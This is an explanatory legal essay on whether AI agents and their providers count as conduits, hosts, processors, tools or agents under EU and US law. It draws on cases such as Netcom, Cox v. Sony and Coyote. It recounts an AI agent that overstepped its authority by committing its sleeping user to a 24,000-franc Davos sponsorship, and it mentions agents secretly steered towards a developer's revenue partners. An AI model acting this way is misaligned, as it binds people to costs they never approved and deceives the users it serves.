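# How the law classifies AI agents: conduit, processor, tool or agent

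## What legal categories decide, and what an AI agent does

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans steps towards a goal and acts through other systems. It can search websites, send messages, change records and make payments, often without a person checking each step. Companies use AI agents to answer customers, screen job applications, write code and process invoices, and individuals use them to shop and book travel. In each case, the software acts on one person's instruction, and its actions affect other people.

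The law has long had separate rules for go-betweens who carry messages, those who store other people's material, those who process data on instruction and those who negotiate for a client, and it treats machines as extensions of whoever operates them. Most of these rules are older than AI agents, and newer statutes do not always add a category for them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the EU AI Act does not define "agent". Lawyers therefore ask which existing category an AI agent, or the company that supplies it, most resembles, and work out the consequences from there.

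*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

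### Attribution, liability and immunity

Facts like these raise three legal questions, and answering one does not settle the others: whose promise it was (attribution), who must pay or face a penalty if nobody keeps it (liability), and whether a rule excuses any company in between (immunity).

Attribution is the legal rule that counts an act as the act of a given person. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission that drafts model trade laws, has a separate article on it in the Model Law on Automated Contracting. According to the guide that accompanies the model law, attribution does no more than connect the output of an automated system to a person rather than to the system. It is ordinarily a first step towards liability, but the rules on mistake may still undo the contract, and the person who used the system may still have a claim against the company that designed or ran it.

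Liability is the duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. It needs its own ground, such as a broken contract, carelessness, a defective product or the breach of a statutory duty. A person can be liable for what someone else did, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's negligence.

Immunity removes liability that might otherwise exist. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main statute on online intermediaries, exempts certain services from liability for illegal content that their users supply. Under its preamble, the exemptions establish only when a provider cannot be liable, and other EU or national law determines when it can be (Council of the EU, 2022). A provider that does not meet the conditions loses a defence, but the claimant must still prove a case. A court can also order an exempt provider to end an infringement.

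The familiar categories address different questions. Conduit and host status mainly concern immunity. Processor status divides duties and the resulting liability between two organisations. Tool and legal agent status mainly concern attribution. The same facts can therefore fall under several categories. A company might be a processor for the personal data that passes through its AI agent, while a court treats the same AI agent as the customer's tool for making contracts.

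### Five familiar categories

A conduit transmits information without starting the transmission, choosing its recipient, or selecting or changing its contents. A telephone company, for example, carries a fraudster's call as it carries any other, and the caller is responsible for the fraud.

A host stores information that its users supply, at their request. For example, a web-hosting company keeps a shop's website on its servers, and the shop decides what the pages contain.

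A processor handles personal data for another organisation, the controller, which decides why and how to process the data. *Application of the GDPR*, a European Commission guide to the EU's data protection law, gives the example of a brewery and its payroll company. The brewery is the controller because it tells the payroll company when to pay wages and who has had a rise. The payroll company, which runs the IT system and stores the data, is the processor.

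A tool has no legal standing, so responsibility falls on the person who uses it. If a builder's hammer breaks a window, the window's owner complains to the builder, or perhaps to the manufacturer if a defective head flew off.

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another person, the principal, and has the power to bind them. An estate agent acting for a seller is an everyday example, though the job carries little of this power.

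isurv's *Thuman v Best*, a note on an English case of 1907, records Mr Justice Parker's view that estate agents find offers and submit them to their clients, and have no general authority to enter into contracts. They need express authority, or a power of attorney, to sign a sale. An auctioneer, as Estates Gazette explains, has implied authority to sign for both sides. A representative may thus have every authority to look for a deal and none to close it. Yao reads the Davos case in much the same way: Heyneman had authorised the AI agent to arrange access to the event, and had not authorised it to commit him to a major payment.

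### The working cycle of an AI agent

A language model on its own responds to a prompt with text, and the user decides what to do with it, such as whether to send a draft email. An AI agent adds a connection to outside services and a loop that keeps running until the task is complete or the software stops. Yao gives the example of a user who asks for the cheapest flight to a conference next week. The loop might run as follows.

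1. The AI agent receives the goal from the user, together with any standing instructions that the companies behind it have written.
2. It breaks the goal into tasks: find the dates and place of the conference, search for flights, compare prices, pay.
3. It calls outside services, such as the user's calendar and several airlines' booking systems.
4. It reads the results. The cheapest flight, say, lands two hours after the conference opens.
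5. It revises the plan and searches for flights on the evening before, which may add a task that the user never mentioned, such as finding a hotel.
6. It acts: it enters the payment details and completes the booking.

The middle steps of the cycle can repeat many times, and each repetition depends on the result of the previous one. Neither the user nor the company that built the AI agent needs to have chosen the flight, or even the method of choosing it. According to Nannini and colleagues, an AI agent differs from a language model on its own chiefly because it can call outside software, and those calls let it change things in the world. For example, a customer-service AI agent can refund an order as well as look it up.

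AI agents vary in how often the cycle pauses for a human. Some ask for confirmation before every action, and others run from goal to result unattended. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats this as a design decision separate from capability. Developers can make a very capable AI agent stop for feedback at regular intervals, or let a weaker one run alone on a narrow task. So when an AI agent takes a harmful step without human review, it is usually because a person or company decided to let it act without that review.

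### Who stands around the AI agent

Several parties contribute to one booking. Suppose an employer supplies the AI agent to its staff, and an employee asks for the flight.

| Party | Role in the booking | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model | The model's general limits and known failures, but not each use that others make of it | Training and the model's general behaviour |
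| Provider | Builds the travel AI agent on the model and supplies it | How it combined the model, the standing instructions and the outside services | Those instructions, the available services and the points at which the AI agent asks for approval |
| Deployer | The employer, which puts the AI agent to work | Its own business, staff and customers | Which accounts and budgets the AI agent can reach, and who supervises it |
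| User | The employee who gives the instruction | What she wants and why | The goal, and any approval the AI agent requests |
| Outside service | The airline or payment company | The request that arrives, though often not whether a person reviewed it | Whether to accept the request, and on what terms |
| Affected third person | For example, a colleague whose passport details end up in the wrong booking | Usually nothing until the harm appears | Nothing in the chain |

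One company can fill several of these roles. A model developer may sell its own AI agent, or a business may build one for itself. When a consumer uses an agent at home, there is no deployer. As more companies are involved, knowledge of the system is divided among more of them. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that nobody in such a chain has a complete picture of how the system works. They explain that the business at the end of the chain may not learn of a risk because its suppliers keep information confidential, because a supplier does not know that it has created the risk, or because the risk arises only when separately built components run together.

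Someone else can also control an AI agent's steps without the user seeing it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* notes that a developer can give a shopping agent hidden instructions to prefer retailers that share revenue with the developer. The user still chooses the goal, but the developer's commercial interest affects how the agent pursues it.

UNCITRAL's earlier texts on electronic commerce assumed that one or both parties to a contract programmed or operated the system, or had someone do so for them. The newer model law assumes that parties also use systems that third parties operate, and over which they have limited control. A business that wrote its own ordering program could inspect its rules, but the employer in the table has rented an AI agent whose model it did not train.

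### Choosing the goal and choosing the steps

Computer scientists use the terms "solution autonomy" and "goal autonomy" to describe the split between user and AI agent. Solution autonomy is autonomy over means, while goal autonomy is the stronger power to generate one's own ends. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for functional agency: a system must generate actions directed at an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt its behaviour when that relation changes. A system that meets these conditions has solution autonomy. A thermostat does not meet them, because it heats and cools at fixed thresholds and cannot adapt.

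Reed and colleagues apply the distinction to law. In their account, only the human user has goal autonomy, and the user grants the AI agent solution autonomy. For example, the employee decides to fly to the conference and leaves the AI agent to decide how to find and buy the ticket.

The line between the two is less firm than the terms suggest. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) sets out five levels of autonomy and leaves ownership of the goal with the human at every one. As the levels rise, the AI agent first takes over executing tasks, then forming them, then breaking the goal into parts, and at the top two levels interpreting the goal itself. Software that interprets a goal has some influence over what the goal is. In the Davos case, sponsorship was a means of getting Heyneman into the event, but it was also a large financial commitment in itself. Yao accepts that ordinary language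 about the scope of an authorisation can support either reading here, and proposes asking whether the sponsorship was part of a plan the user shared or a route the AI agent selected and never put to him. When the goal is vaguer, the user's choice of it is weaker evidence of consent to any particular step.

Legal categories leave little room for this division of labour. On a telephone line, the caller chooses the number and the words. The shop decides what its web host will store, the brewery decides whom the payroll company will pay, and the builder decides where the hammer lands. An estate agent does choose many of his own steps, but he is a person, and the law of agency depends on that. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship in which two persons consent to one acting for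 the other and under the other's control. Most of the categories therefore assume that either a person chooses the steps or nobody does, whereas an AI agent chooses steps but is not a person.

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on English law and new technology, started from the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable. Responsibility therefore has to fall elsewhere, as Freshfields summarises the reasoning. The Taskforce concluded that existing English law can generally allocate that responsibility without a wholly new regime for AI.

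Reed and colleagues argue that responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took against them. They see a difficulty with AI agents, whose steps may be hard for anyone in the chain to predict. UNCITRAL's model law deals with part of this problem, since it covers systems that do not behave deterministically and does not let a party escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected. But it applies only to forming and performing contracts, and it leaves the question of who must pay to other law.

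## The provider as a mere conduit

Conduit status would protect the provider of an AI agent more fully than any other category. If the provider of Heyneman's AI agent had the same legal status as a telephone company, it could respond to complaints about the Davos messages by saying that it had only carried them.

### Why the law excuses carriers

A carrier handles far more traffic than its staff could read, and it does not decide what its customers send. Holding it liable for unlawful messages would also change how it treats lawful ones. It can rarely tell from a complaint whether a customer has broken the law, so its easiest precaution would be to block whatever attracted a complaint and disconnect the customer. Much of the harm would fall on people who had done nothing wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* explains that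 the US Congress also feared that crippling liability for users' copyright infringement would stifle investment in the internet.

The argument that a provider is a mere conduit is older than the internet. Common carriers such as railways and telephone companies traditionally had to serve anyone who would pay, and it would be harsh to hold a company liable for what customers it could not refuse did. US communications law likewise defines telecommunications as a passive service, transmitting information the user chooses between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content.

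Copyright law took up the idea in 1976. Cable operators were using telephone lines to retransmit television signals, which raised the concern that the telephone companies would themselves infringe copyright. Nimmer (2019), in *Volition in Violation of Copyright*, recounts that Congress responded with an exemption for "passive carriers", which only provide wires, cables or other channels for others to use. He adds that telephone companies needed the exemption because nobody at the time thought to argue that a company without "volition" could not infringe.

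### Netcom and volitional conduct

That argument arose with the internet. Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister turned critic of the church, posted copyrighted Scientology texts to a discussion group on Usenet, a worldwide network of such groups. He connected through a bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from his home for about 500 paying users, which reached the internet through Netcom, a large access provider. The computers along the way automatically copied each posting. Klemesrud's system kept its copies for three days and Netcom's for eleven. When the copyright owners asked Netcom to block Erlich, Netcom replied that it could not screen his postings in advance and that blocking him meant blocking everyone else on Klemesrud's system.

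The owners sued all three. Direct infringement, in which the defendant itself makes the copy, requires no intent, so they argued that the copies on Netcom's computers were enough. Judge Whyte rejected this argument in *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Communication Services Inc* (1995). He compared Netcom to the owner of a copying machine who lets the public use it, and held that direct infringement still requires "some element of volition or causation". Otherwise, every Usenet server in the world would have infringed by passing on Erlich's message. A warning from the copyright owner made no difference to this claim, but it could matter to contributory infringement, which means knowingly helping someone else infringe. Whyte left that claim open because the parties still disputed relevant facts.

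Lawyers have argued ever since about what "volition" adds. Nimmer reads the phrase as ordinary legal causation. On his reading, a defendant may have contributed to an infringement and still be too remote from it to be responsible. This suits AI agents better than looking for a will inside the software, because it focuses on whose conduct produced the copy.

Under that approach, the provider of an AI agent has a respectable argument that it, like Netcom, has merely kept a system running. *When the machine gets you in trouble*, a post on the law blog internetcases, reasons that the user sends the agent out to achieve an objective, so the user's deliberate act is closely connected to whatever the software does in pursuit of it.

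The comparison to a passive copying machine weakens once the software chooses what to copy. Whyte described the bulletin board's contribution as "automatic and indiscriminate", and Netcom's server treated every message alike. Suppose a user asks an AI agent for a brochure about a hotel, and the AI agent finds a photographer's picture online and copies it into the brochure. Erlich had picked the texts he posted, but here the AI agent picked the picture, which the user had never seen.

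The US Supreme Court has also held that automation does not settle the matter. Aereo's system sent broadcast television to subscribers over the internet, acting only when a subscriber picked a programme, but in 2014 the Court treated Aereo itself as performing the copyrighted works. internetcases attributes the difference from Netcom to design, since Aereo had built its whole system to retransmit broadcasts, whereas Netcom's copies were a side effect of running a news server. The post suggests that courts weigh how precisely the user defined the objective, whether the system is general-purpose or built for the unlawful result, and whether that result came from ordinary use or from a path the intermediary engineered. It draws these factors partly from *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a 2026 decision that treated a browsing agent as its user's tool, but they are the post's own synthesis, not a test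 the courts have announced. The factors conflict in the brochure example, because the AI agent is general-purpose, which favours the provider, but the user left the choice of pictures entirely open, which does not.

### The conditions in the statutes

In 1998 the US Congress considered a short bill that would have written Netcom's result into law by giving providers immunity for any automatic transmission or storage of material they did not select. It passed a longer and stricter statute instead. Nimmer concludes that automatic copying alone should no longer excuse a provider, because Congress set its own conditions for immunity. The conditions for carriers are in section 512(a) of the Copyright Act (Title 17 of the U.S. Code).

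The EU's conditions date from 2000, when Article 12 of the e-Commerce Directive created the category of "mere conduit". According to LexisNexis' *EU Digital Services Act*, the exemptions in the Digital Services Act (DSA) replaced those in the directive on 17 February 2024. The conduit rule is now Article 4 of the DSA.

| Subject | Section 512(a): five conditions | Article 4 DSA: three conditions |
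|---|---|---|
| Starting the transmission | Someone other than the provider starts it or directs it | The provider does not initiate it |
| Choosing the material | An automatic technical process carries the material, and the provider does not select it | The provider neither selects nor modifies the information (a single condition) |
| Choosing the recipient | The provider does not select recipients, except as an automatic response to another person's request | The provider does not select the receiver |
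| Keeping copies | Outsiders cannot ordinarily get at any copy, and intended recipients can do so only for as long as the transmission reasonably requires | Not a separate condition, but the exemption covers only automatic, transient storage that serves the transmission and lasts no longer than it reasonably needs |
| Changing the material | The content passes through unmodified | Covered by the condition on selecting and modifying |

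A provider must meet every condition that applies to it. In US litigation, it must also prove that it met them, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Copyright—Affirmative Defense—Limitation on Liability for Transitory Digital Network Communications*.

Section 512 also limits which providers qualify for its protection. For carriers, it defines a service provider as a business that offers connections between points a user specifies, for material of the user's choosing, without modifying the content. This definition is almost the same as that of telecommunications. The provider must also have a policy of terminating the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and must not interfere with the standard technical measures that copyright owners use to protect their works.

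Section 512(a) concerns only copyright, while Article 4 covers any type of liability for any type of illegal content, so it could also protect a carrier against a defamation claim.

Neither law requires a carrier to monitor its traffic. A US carrier also does not have to operate the notice-and-takedown procedure that applies to hosts. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that, in practice, the transmission is over by the time a complaint reaches an access provider, so there is nothing to take down.

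### How an AI agent measures up

An AI agent that sends a user's dictated sentence to a colleague at an address the user gives, and keeps no lasting copy, can meet every condition in the table. Heyneman's instruction was different because it left the agent to work out whom to contact and what to write.

The provider's best argument concerns who started the messages. Section 512(a) is satisfied if someone other than the provider directed the transmission, and Heyneman directed the AI agent to arrange his access to the event. Article 4 doesn't mention direction, so the provider would have to persuade a court that Heyneman initiated messages he did not know about, at moments he did not choose. That argument might succeed, since no employee of the provider chose those moments either.

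The choice of recipient is harder to reconcile with conduit status. The US exception for automatic responses might cover an AI agent that looks up the address of a person the user has named, but it does not easily cover one that works out which people connected with an event might be useful and writes to them. Section 512's definition raises the same problem, because Heyneman had not specified the points between which the messages would travel. Article 4 has no exception for automatic responses.

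The contents of the messages are even harder to fit within the exemption. An AI agent that negotiates writes its own messages, so there is nothing to transmit until it has written them. Article 4 of the DSA protects the transmission of information provided by a user, whom the DSA calls a "recipient of the service". According to the preamble to the text adopted by the Council of the EU, the exemptions do not cover information that comes from the provider itself. The provider could argue that the messages came from Heyneman, who gave the instruction, but that instruction was a request for a speaking slot and did not include an offer to pay 24,000 Swiss francs.

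A provider might also point to the words "automatic technical process" in section 512(a), since its software runs without staff. But the same condition forbids the provider to select the material, and that requirement would add little if automation always ruled out selection. A provider can still argue that its software's selections are not its own. This argument is weakest when the provider has shaped the choice, as with the shopping agent that favours its developer's commercial partners.

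The DSA's preamble requires that a conduit be "in no way involved" with the information, but it permits technical manipulation that leaves the integrity of the information intact. Compressing or encrypting a message should pass this test. A summary leaves material out, and a translation replaces every word and can alter the sense, so a provider that offers either has a much weaker claim to be a conduit. AI agents routinely summarize and translate messages to and from the user. An agent that reads forty flight offers and shows the user three, for example, has selected and rewritten what the airlines sent.

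Ershad Tavanadoost's thesis, *Reconceptualizing Information Society Services (ISS) in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), takes a similar view of generative AI in general. It argues that EU law built its intermediary categories for services that carry or store other people's information, whereas generative systems also create content. It proposes a new category, the "Enhanced Generative Intermediary". For the conduit category, AI agents strengthen the thesis's objection because they may choose who receives a message and when, as well as what it says.

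The remaining issue is the copies an AI agent makes. It has to hold the results of earlier steps while it works, which a provider could plausibly describe as transient storage. But many AI agents also have a memory that lasts from one task to the next. If an AI agent keeps a traveller's passport number for her next trip, the copy is not needed for any current transmission and has been kept longer than either statute allows.

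### Parts of the system that can qualify

A provider may still claim conduit status for part of an AI agent when the agent as a whole does not qualify. Section 512 treats transmission, caching, storage and linking as separate functions, each with its own criteria. Under the DSA's preamble, an intermediary service can likewise form part of another service, and its classification depends on its technical functions, assessed case by case. *Who does the DSA apply to?*, published by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that applies the act, gives these examples of mere conduits: internet access, direct messaging, virtual private networks, internet telephony and the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses.

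Any AI agent relies on several of these services. The company that connects the deployer's office to the internet is a conduit whether people or software use the connection. A messaging company that delivers what the AI agent has written is also a conduit, since someone else supplied both the text and the address. A business that only runs a relay between AI agents and airlines' booking systems, forwarding each request unchanged, also has a good claim to be a conduit. The same reasoning could cover a component within the provider's own system that passes on a user's dictated words unchanged.

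The mere conduit category does not cover the components that plan the task, pick the contacts, write the messages and rank the results, and most complaints will concern these. If an AI agent emails a defamatory statement about a hotel manager to her employer, the manager objects to the wording. The provider gains little by showing that it delivered the email faithfully, because its own software wrote it.

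### Health data and the agent's memory

US health privacy law uses the idea of a conduit to decide whether a company has any duties towards the data it handles, rather than whether it is liable for what a message contains. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) governs what hospitals, insurers and similar bodies do with patients' information. A company that handles this information for them is usually a "business associate" and must itself comply with HIPAA's rules. The postal service carries medical letters but is not a business associate, because it is a conduit.

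Cloud storage companies generally cannot use the same exception, the US Department of Health and Human Services says in *Can a CSP be considered to be a “conduit” like the postal service*. The exception covers services that only transmit information, including any temporary storage incidental to the transmission. A company that stores health information is a business associate even if the information is encrypted and the company has no key, so it cannot rely on a carrier's usual excuse that it cannot see what it carries. The department reasons that such a company has more persistent access to the information than a carrier does.

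Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to reschedule appointments by text message, and the agent records that a patient has dialysis on Tuesdays. If that record is stored on the AI provider's servers, the provider maintains health information and is not a conduit. The department was writing about cloud companies, but its reasoning does not depend on how the stored information is later used.

Switching off the memory would remove the persistent storage, but the provider still might not qualify as a conduit. To move an appointment, the AI agent has to read the patient's reply, compare it with the clinic's calendar and compose an answer, all of which goes beyond transmission. The provider also might not qualify if the clinic keeps the memory on its own computers but the provider's servers still process each message.

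The parts of a service are also harder to treat separately under HIPAA than under the copyright statute. Under the department's guidance, a company that stores and transmits health information for a customer is a business associate for the transmission as well. A provider could therefore be a conduit under section 512 for one component of its service and still be subject to HIPAA because of that component when the customer is a hospital.

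### Access providers after Cox v. Sony

Failing to qualify for section 512(a) matters only if copyright law would otherwise make the company liable. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court made such liability much less likely for access providers.

In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record labels sent Cox Communications, an internet access provider, more than 163,000 notices about connections that people were using to share music. Cox had a thirteen-stage policy of warnings and suspensions. Ochoa reports that over those two years it cut off 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. In an earlier case, an appeals court had decided that Cox did not qualify for the safe harbour because it had not reasonably implemented a policy against repeat infringers. A jury then found Cox liable for the infringement of 10,017 works and awarded the labels $1 billion. The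 appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but upheld the finding of contributory infringement because Cox had kept serving customers it knew were infringing.

The Supreme Court heard the case in December 2025 and ruled unanimously for Cox on 25 March 2026. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, held that a provider is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider induced the infringement, for example by advertising the service for that purpose, or that the service is "tailored" to infringement, with no substantial lawful use. Continuing to serve particular customers while knowing that they infringe is not enough. Cox therefore escaped liability for contributory infringement without needing the safe harbour.

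Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but objected to the rule. She would have kept the possibility of liability for aiding and abetting, but found that Cox lacked the necessary intent because it could not tell who was infringing. A notice about a family's connection does not show whether the infringer was a particular member of the household or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. The same problem arose with the hospitals, military bases and university housing that Cox served. She warned that the majority had made the safe harbour obsolete, because access providers no longer face a realistic risk of secondary liability whatever they do about infringement.

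Ochoa would have preferred her approach. He criticises the majority for relying on a 1984 decision about video recorders, whose maker had no contact with its customers after the sale. An access provider has a continuing relationship with its users and can learn which accounts cause trouble. His point is stronger against the provider of an AI agent, whose servers may process every instruction and step. But the majority's rule depends on the provider's intent, and knowing more does not by itself establish intent.

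The decision reaches beyond access providers. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects it to make copyright claims harder to win against AI companies when users infringe with the companies' tools. A general-purpose AI agent has many lawful uses, and few providers will promote theirs for infringement. A provider may therefore avoid liability for its users' infringement under *Cox* even though it could not qualify as a conduit.

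But the protection has gaps. The ruling concerns copyright, and Ochoa notes that under the Supreme Court's trademark test, a supplier is still liable if it continues to serve someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. The ruling also left in place vicarious liability, which applies to a company that can supervise the infringer and profits directly from the infringement, even if it does not know of it. The appeals court had cleared Cox of vicarious liability because its subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online. A provider that controls what its AI agent may do and takes a commission on each transaction would find it harder to make that argument.

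Direct infringement is the larger gap in the provider's protection when an AI agent is involved. In Cox, people chose and shared the music, and the dispute was over whether the company was liable for their infringement. The AI agent alone chose the photograph in the hotel brochure. The photographer could therefore claim that the provider itself made the copy, and the provider would have to argue, as Netcom did, that the copying was someone else's act. If that argument failed, the provider could be liable even if it had not intended to infringe, because direct infringement does not require intent.

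## The provider as a host or a search engine

An AI agent that remembers a traveller's passport number keeps it too long to be a conduit. A host may keep information for as long as its user wants, so a provider whose AI agent has a memory could claim to be a host. Hosts get weaker protection than conduits, because a host that learns of illegal material must act on it.

### The hosting exemption

Article 6 of the DSA exempts hosts from liability under certain conditions, in almost the same words as the earlier Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive. Becker and Lubbers (2026) explain in *New CJEU judgment* that a host is exempt as long as it does not know of illegal activity or content. To be exempt from damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps the exemption only if it promptly removes the material or blocks access to it. The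 exemption does not apply when the user acts under the provider's authority or control.

Suppose a user saves a competitor's stolen customer list in an AI agent's memory. The provider did not choose the file and may never look at it. Until the competitor complains, the provider can claim the same exemption from liability as a web-hosting company, and after the complaint it can delete the file. But if the agent has already emailed everyone on the list, deleting the file does not recall the emails. The exemption is based on the assumption that the harm comes from material that someone can take down, but much of what an AI agent does is finished before anyone complains.

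Being a host also does not exempt a provider from data protection law, according to Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible*, which reports a December 2025 judgment.

### The case for treating generative services as hosts

Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service under the DSA. Their argument starts with prompts, which the user supplies and the service stores so that the user can return to a conversation, continue it or share it. They reason that sending a prompt is an implicit request to store it, even if few people use a chatbot for that purpose, because the service could not otherwise hold a coherent conversation. They find support in the DSA's preamble, which mentions a "direct request" when explaining public dissemination but not when discussing storage.

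Their clearer example is the custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a paying user creates by adding instructions and documents. The user uploads this material deliberately, expects it to stay until she deletes it, and can make the GPT available to every other user. The provider's role here is close to that of a web host for a shop.

Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that ChatGPT fits the DSA's definition of an online search engine. Article 3(j) defines one as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". ChatGPT can search the web and summarise what it finds, with links. Their argument also covers answers that ChatGPT gives without searching, on the basis that training leaves the model with something that works like an index. This stretches the definition, since a model answering from its training does not search any websites.

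They also classify search engines as hosts, reasoning that search engines store users' queries to personalise results, but acknowledge that scholars disagree.

An AI agent usually stores more for its user than a chatbot does, including standing instructions, calendars, documents and payment details. The argument that a provider hosts its users' stored input therefore applies to agents at least as well as to chatbots. Output is harder to fit within the definition of hosting. Hacker and colleagues wrote in 2023 that large generative models cannot be hosting services because the model, not the user, produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse concede that the outputs fail the hosting test, but reply that the prompts and custom GPTs still pass it.

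That reply is enough for their purpose, which is to make ChatGPT subject to the DSA's duties on managing risk. A provider that wants immunity needs more, because the exemption covers only information the user supplied. If Heyneman had stored a defamatory note in his AI agent, the provider could claim to be the host of that note, but not of the messages that the agent wrote to the Swiss businessman.

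Retrieved web pages do not fit the exemption well either. When an AI agent collects fares from an airline's website, the airline has not asked the provider to store them, and the traveller who receives them did not supply them. Searching the web makes the AI agent more like a search engine, but it also brings in information that no user asked the service to host.

### The neutrality test

Even for information that users supply, a host is protected from liability only if its role was neutral. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set this test in *Google France* in 2010, in a dispute over advertisements that Google displayed when people searched for other companies' trade marks. The Court asked whether Google's conduct was "merely technical, automatic and passive", so that it neither knew of nor controlled the data it stored. Charging advertisers did not by itself make Google's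 role active, but helping to draft the advertisements or select the keywords could.

In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the Court applied the test to an online marketplace. eBay could store sellers' offers, set the terms of its service and take a fee, and still be neutral. It would lose the exemption for an offer if it helped the seller by promoting the offer or optimising its presentation.

An AI agent that writes a user's marketplace listing, picks the best photograph and chooses the search terms gives this kind of help. But eBay's assistance could involve its staff, whereas an AI agent's provider can argue that software did everything and that nobody at the company knew what the listing said. In June 2026 the Court largely ruled out that argument.

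### WebGroup and Coyote System

The judgment of 16 June 2026 joined two French disputes. The first, brought by WebGroup Czech Republic and another Czech company, concerned age checks on pornographic websites. The second concerned Coyote System, a French company whose navigation service collects drivers' reports of roadside checks and passes them on to other drivers. French law lets the authorities temporarily ban such services from rebroadcasting, within a limited area, reports that could reveal certain police operations. Coyote challenged the decree implementing that law. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, asked the CJEU whether a service like Coyote's could be a host, given that the reports came from its users.

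According to De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*, Coyote's software combines drivers' reports, filters out those not confirmed as reliable, and generates traffic information for other drivers, so it does more than relay the reports.

ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) reports that the Court held knowledge and control to be separate grounds for losing the exemption. A provider that controls the information it stores is not a host, even if automation means it never learns what the information is. It exercises control if its algorithm does more than categorise and index the information and determines under what conditions, how and in what order of priority the service broadcasts it. Setting those conditions in advance is enough, even if the provider does not promote, edit or delete anything afterwards.

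The holding, as Becker and Lubbers quote it, also requires that the operator make these choices "in its own interest or that of its service". Using an algorithm only to sort and index users' information so that it is easier to find does not amount to control.

A provider that loses host status under this test also loses the protection against general monitoring duties. Even as a host, Coyote might have to obey the ban, because the Court considered the forbidden reports specific enough for software to block them automatically.

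The Court left it to the Conseil d'État to decide whether Coyote's algorithm amounted to control. In his advisory opinion to the Court, Advocate General Szpunar had thought that the algorithm produced a new body of information. In the headline of its press release, CJEU's *Information society services* (2026), the Court wrote that providers "are liable for the content and information they control". This overstates the ruling, because losing the exemption does not by itself make a provider liable.

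Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment reaches. Conventus Law's *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* expects it to make the defence "largely nugatory" for many modern platforms. De Bandt reads it more narrowly and thinks some ranking and recommendation systems will keep the exemption. The digital rights group EFF objects to the test itself. Its *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026) points out that the case was about relaying drivers' alerts, yet the Court's wording describes the recommendation system of almost every large platform. EFF fears that platforms without protection will remove lawful speech to be safe, which is also the usual argument for protecting conduits.

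The judgment interprets the old directive, and a court might apply the DSA differently. PPC Land's *EU court rules states can force age checks on foreign porn sites* reports that technology lawyer Graham Smith thinks the DSA's preamble uses significantly different language and will lead to new cases. Under one passage of the preamble, indexing information or recommending it according to users' preferences does not by itself give a provider specific knowledge of illegal content. This would help a provider accused of having such knowledge, but it is less useful against *Coyote*, where the deciding issue was control.

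### Software that selects and rewrites

In the earlier example, the AI agent reads forty flight offers, and its software selects the three the user sees and their order. Even if the airlines had uploaded the offers to the provider's servers, as sellers do on eBay, the provider would struggle to call itself neutral after *Coyote*.

The provider's best answer is that the user chose the order of priority. If she asked for the cheapest flight, for example, the software sorted by price in her interest. This argument is persuasive when the user sets a single, measurable criterion. It is less so when she asks for "a good hotel" and the provider's system determines what counts as good. It fails if the provider has instructed the AI agent to prefer sellers that pay the provider a commission, because the provider is then choosing in its own interest. The words "or that of its service" create a further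 risk for providers, since a company can usually be said to rank results to improve its service.

Rewriting is harder still to reconcile with hosting. Coyote's software turned several drivers' reports into one alert. An AI agent might read two hundred reviews of a hotel and tell the user that guests complain of bedbugs. If no review mentions bedbugs, only the provider's software produced the statement the hotel objects to. Removing the reviews would not help the hotel, and the provider cannot name a user who supplied the statement.

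The exemption fits best where the AI agent only stores a user's files and returns them. As with conduits, a provider may qualify for the storage component alone. *Coyote* is also less likely to defeat the exemption here, because it concerned information that a service broadcasts to other people. But the same AI agent may later take a fact from a stored file and put it in a message to a stranger. The provider would then be the host of the file but would have to defend the message on another basis.

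### ChatGPT as a very large online search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", which subjects it to the DSA's strictest rules. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission publishes such figures as companies report them, without endorsing their counting methods. Only Google Search, with 364 million, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, were already in the category.

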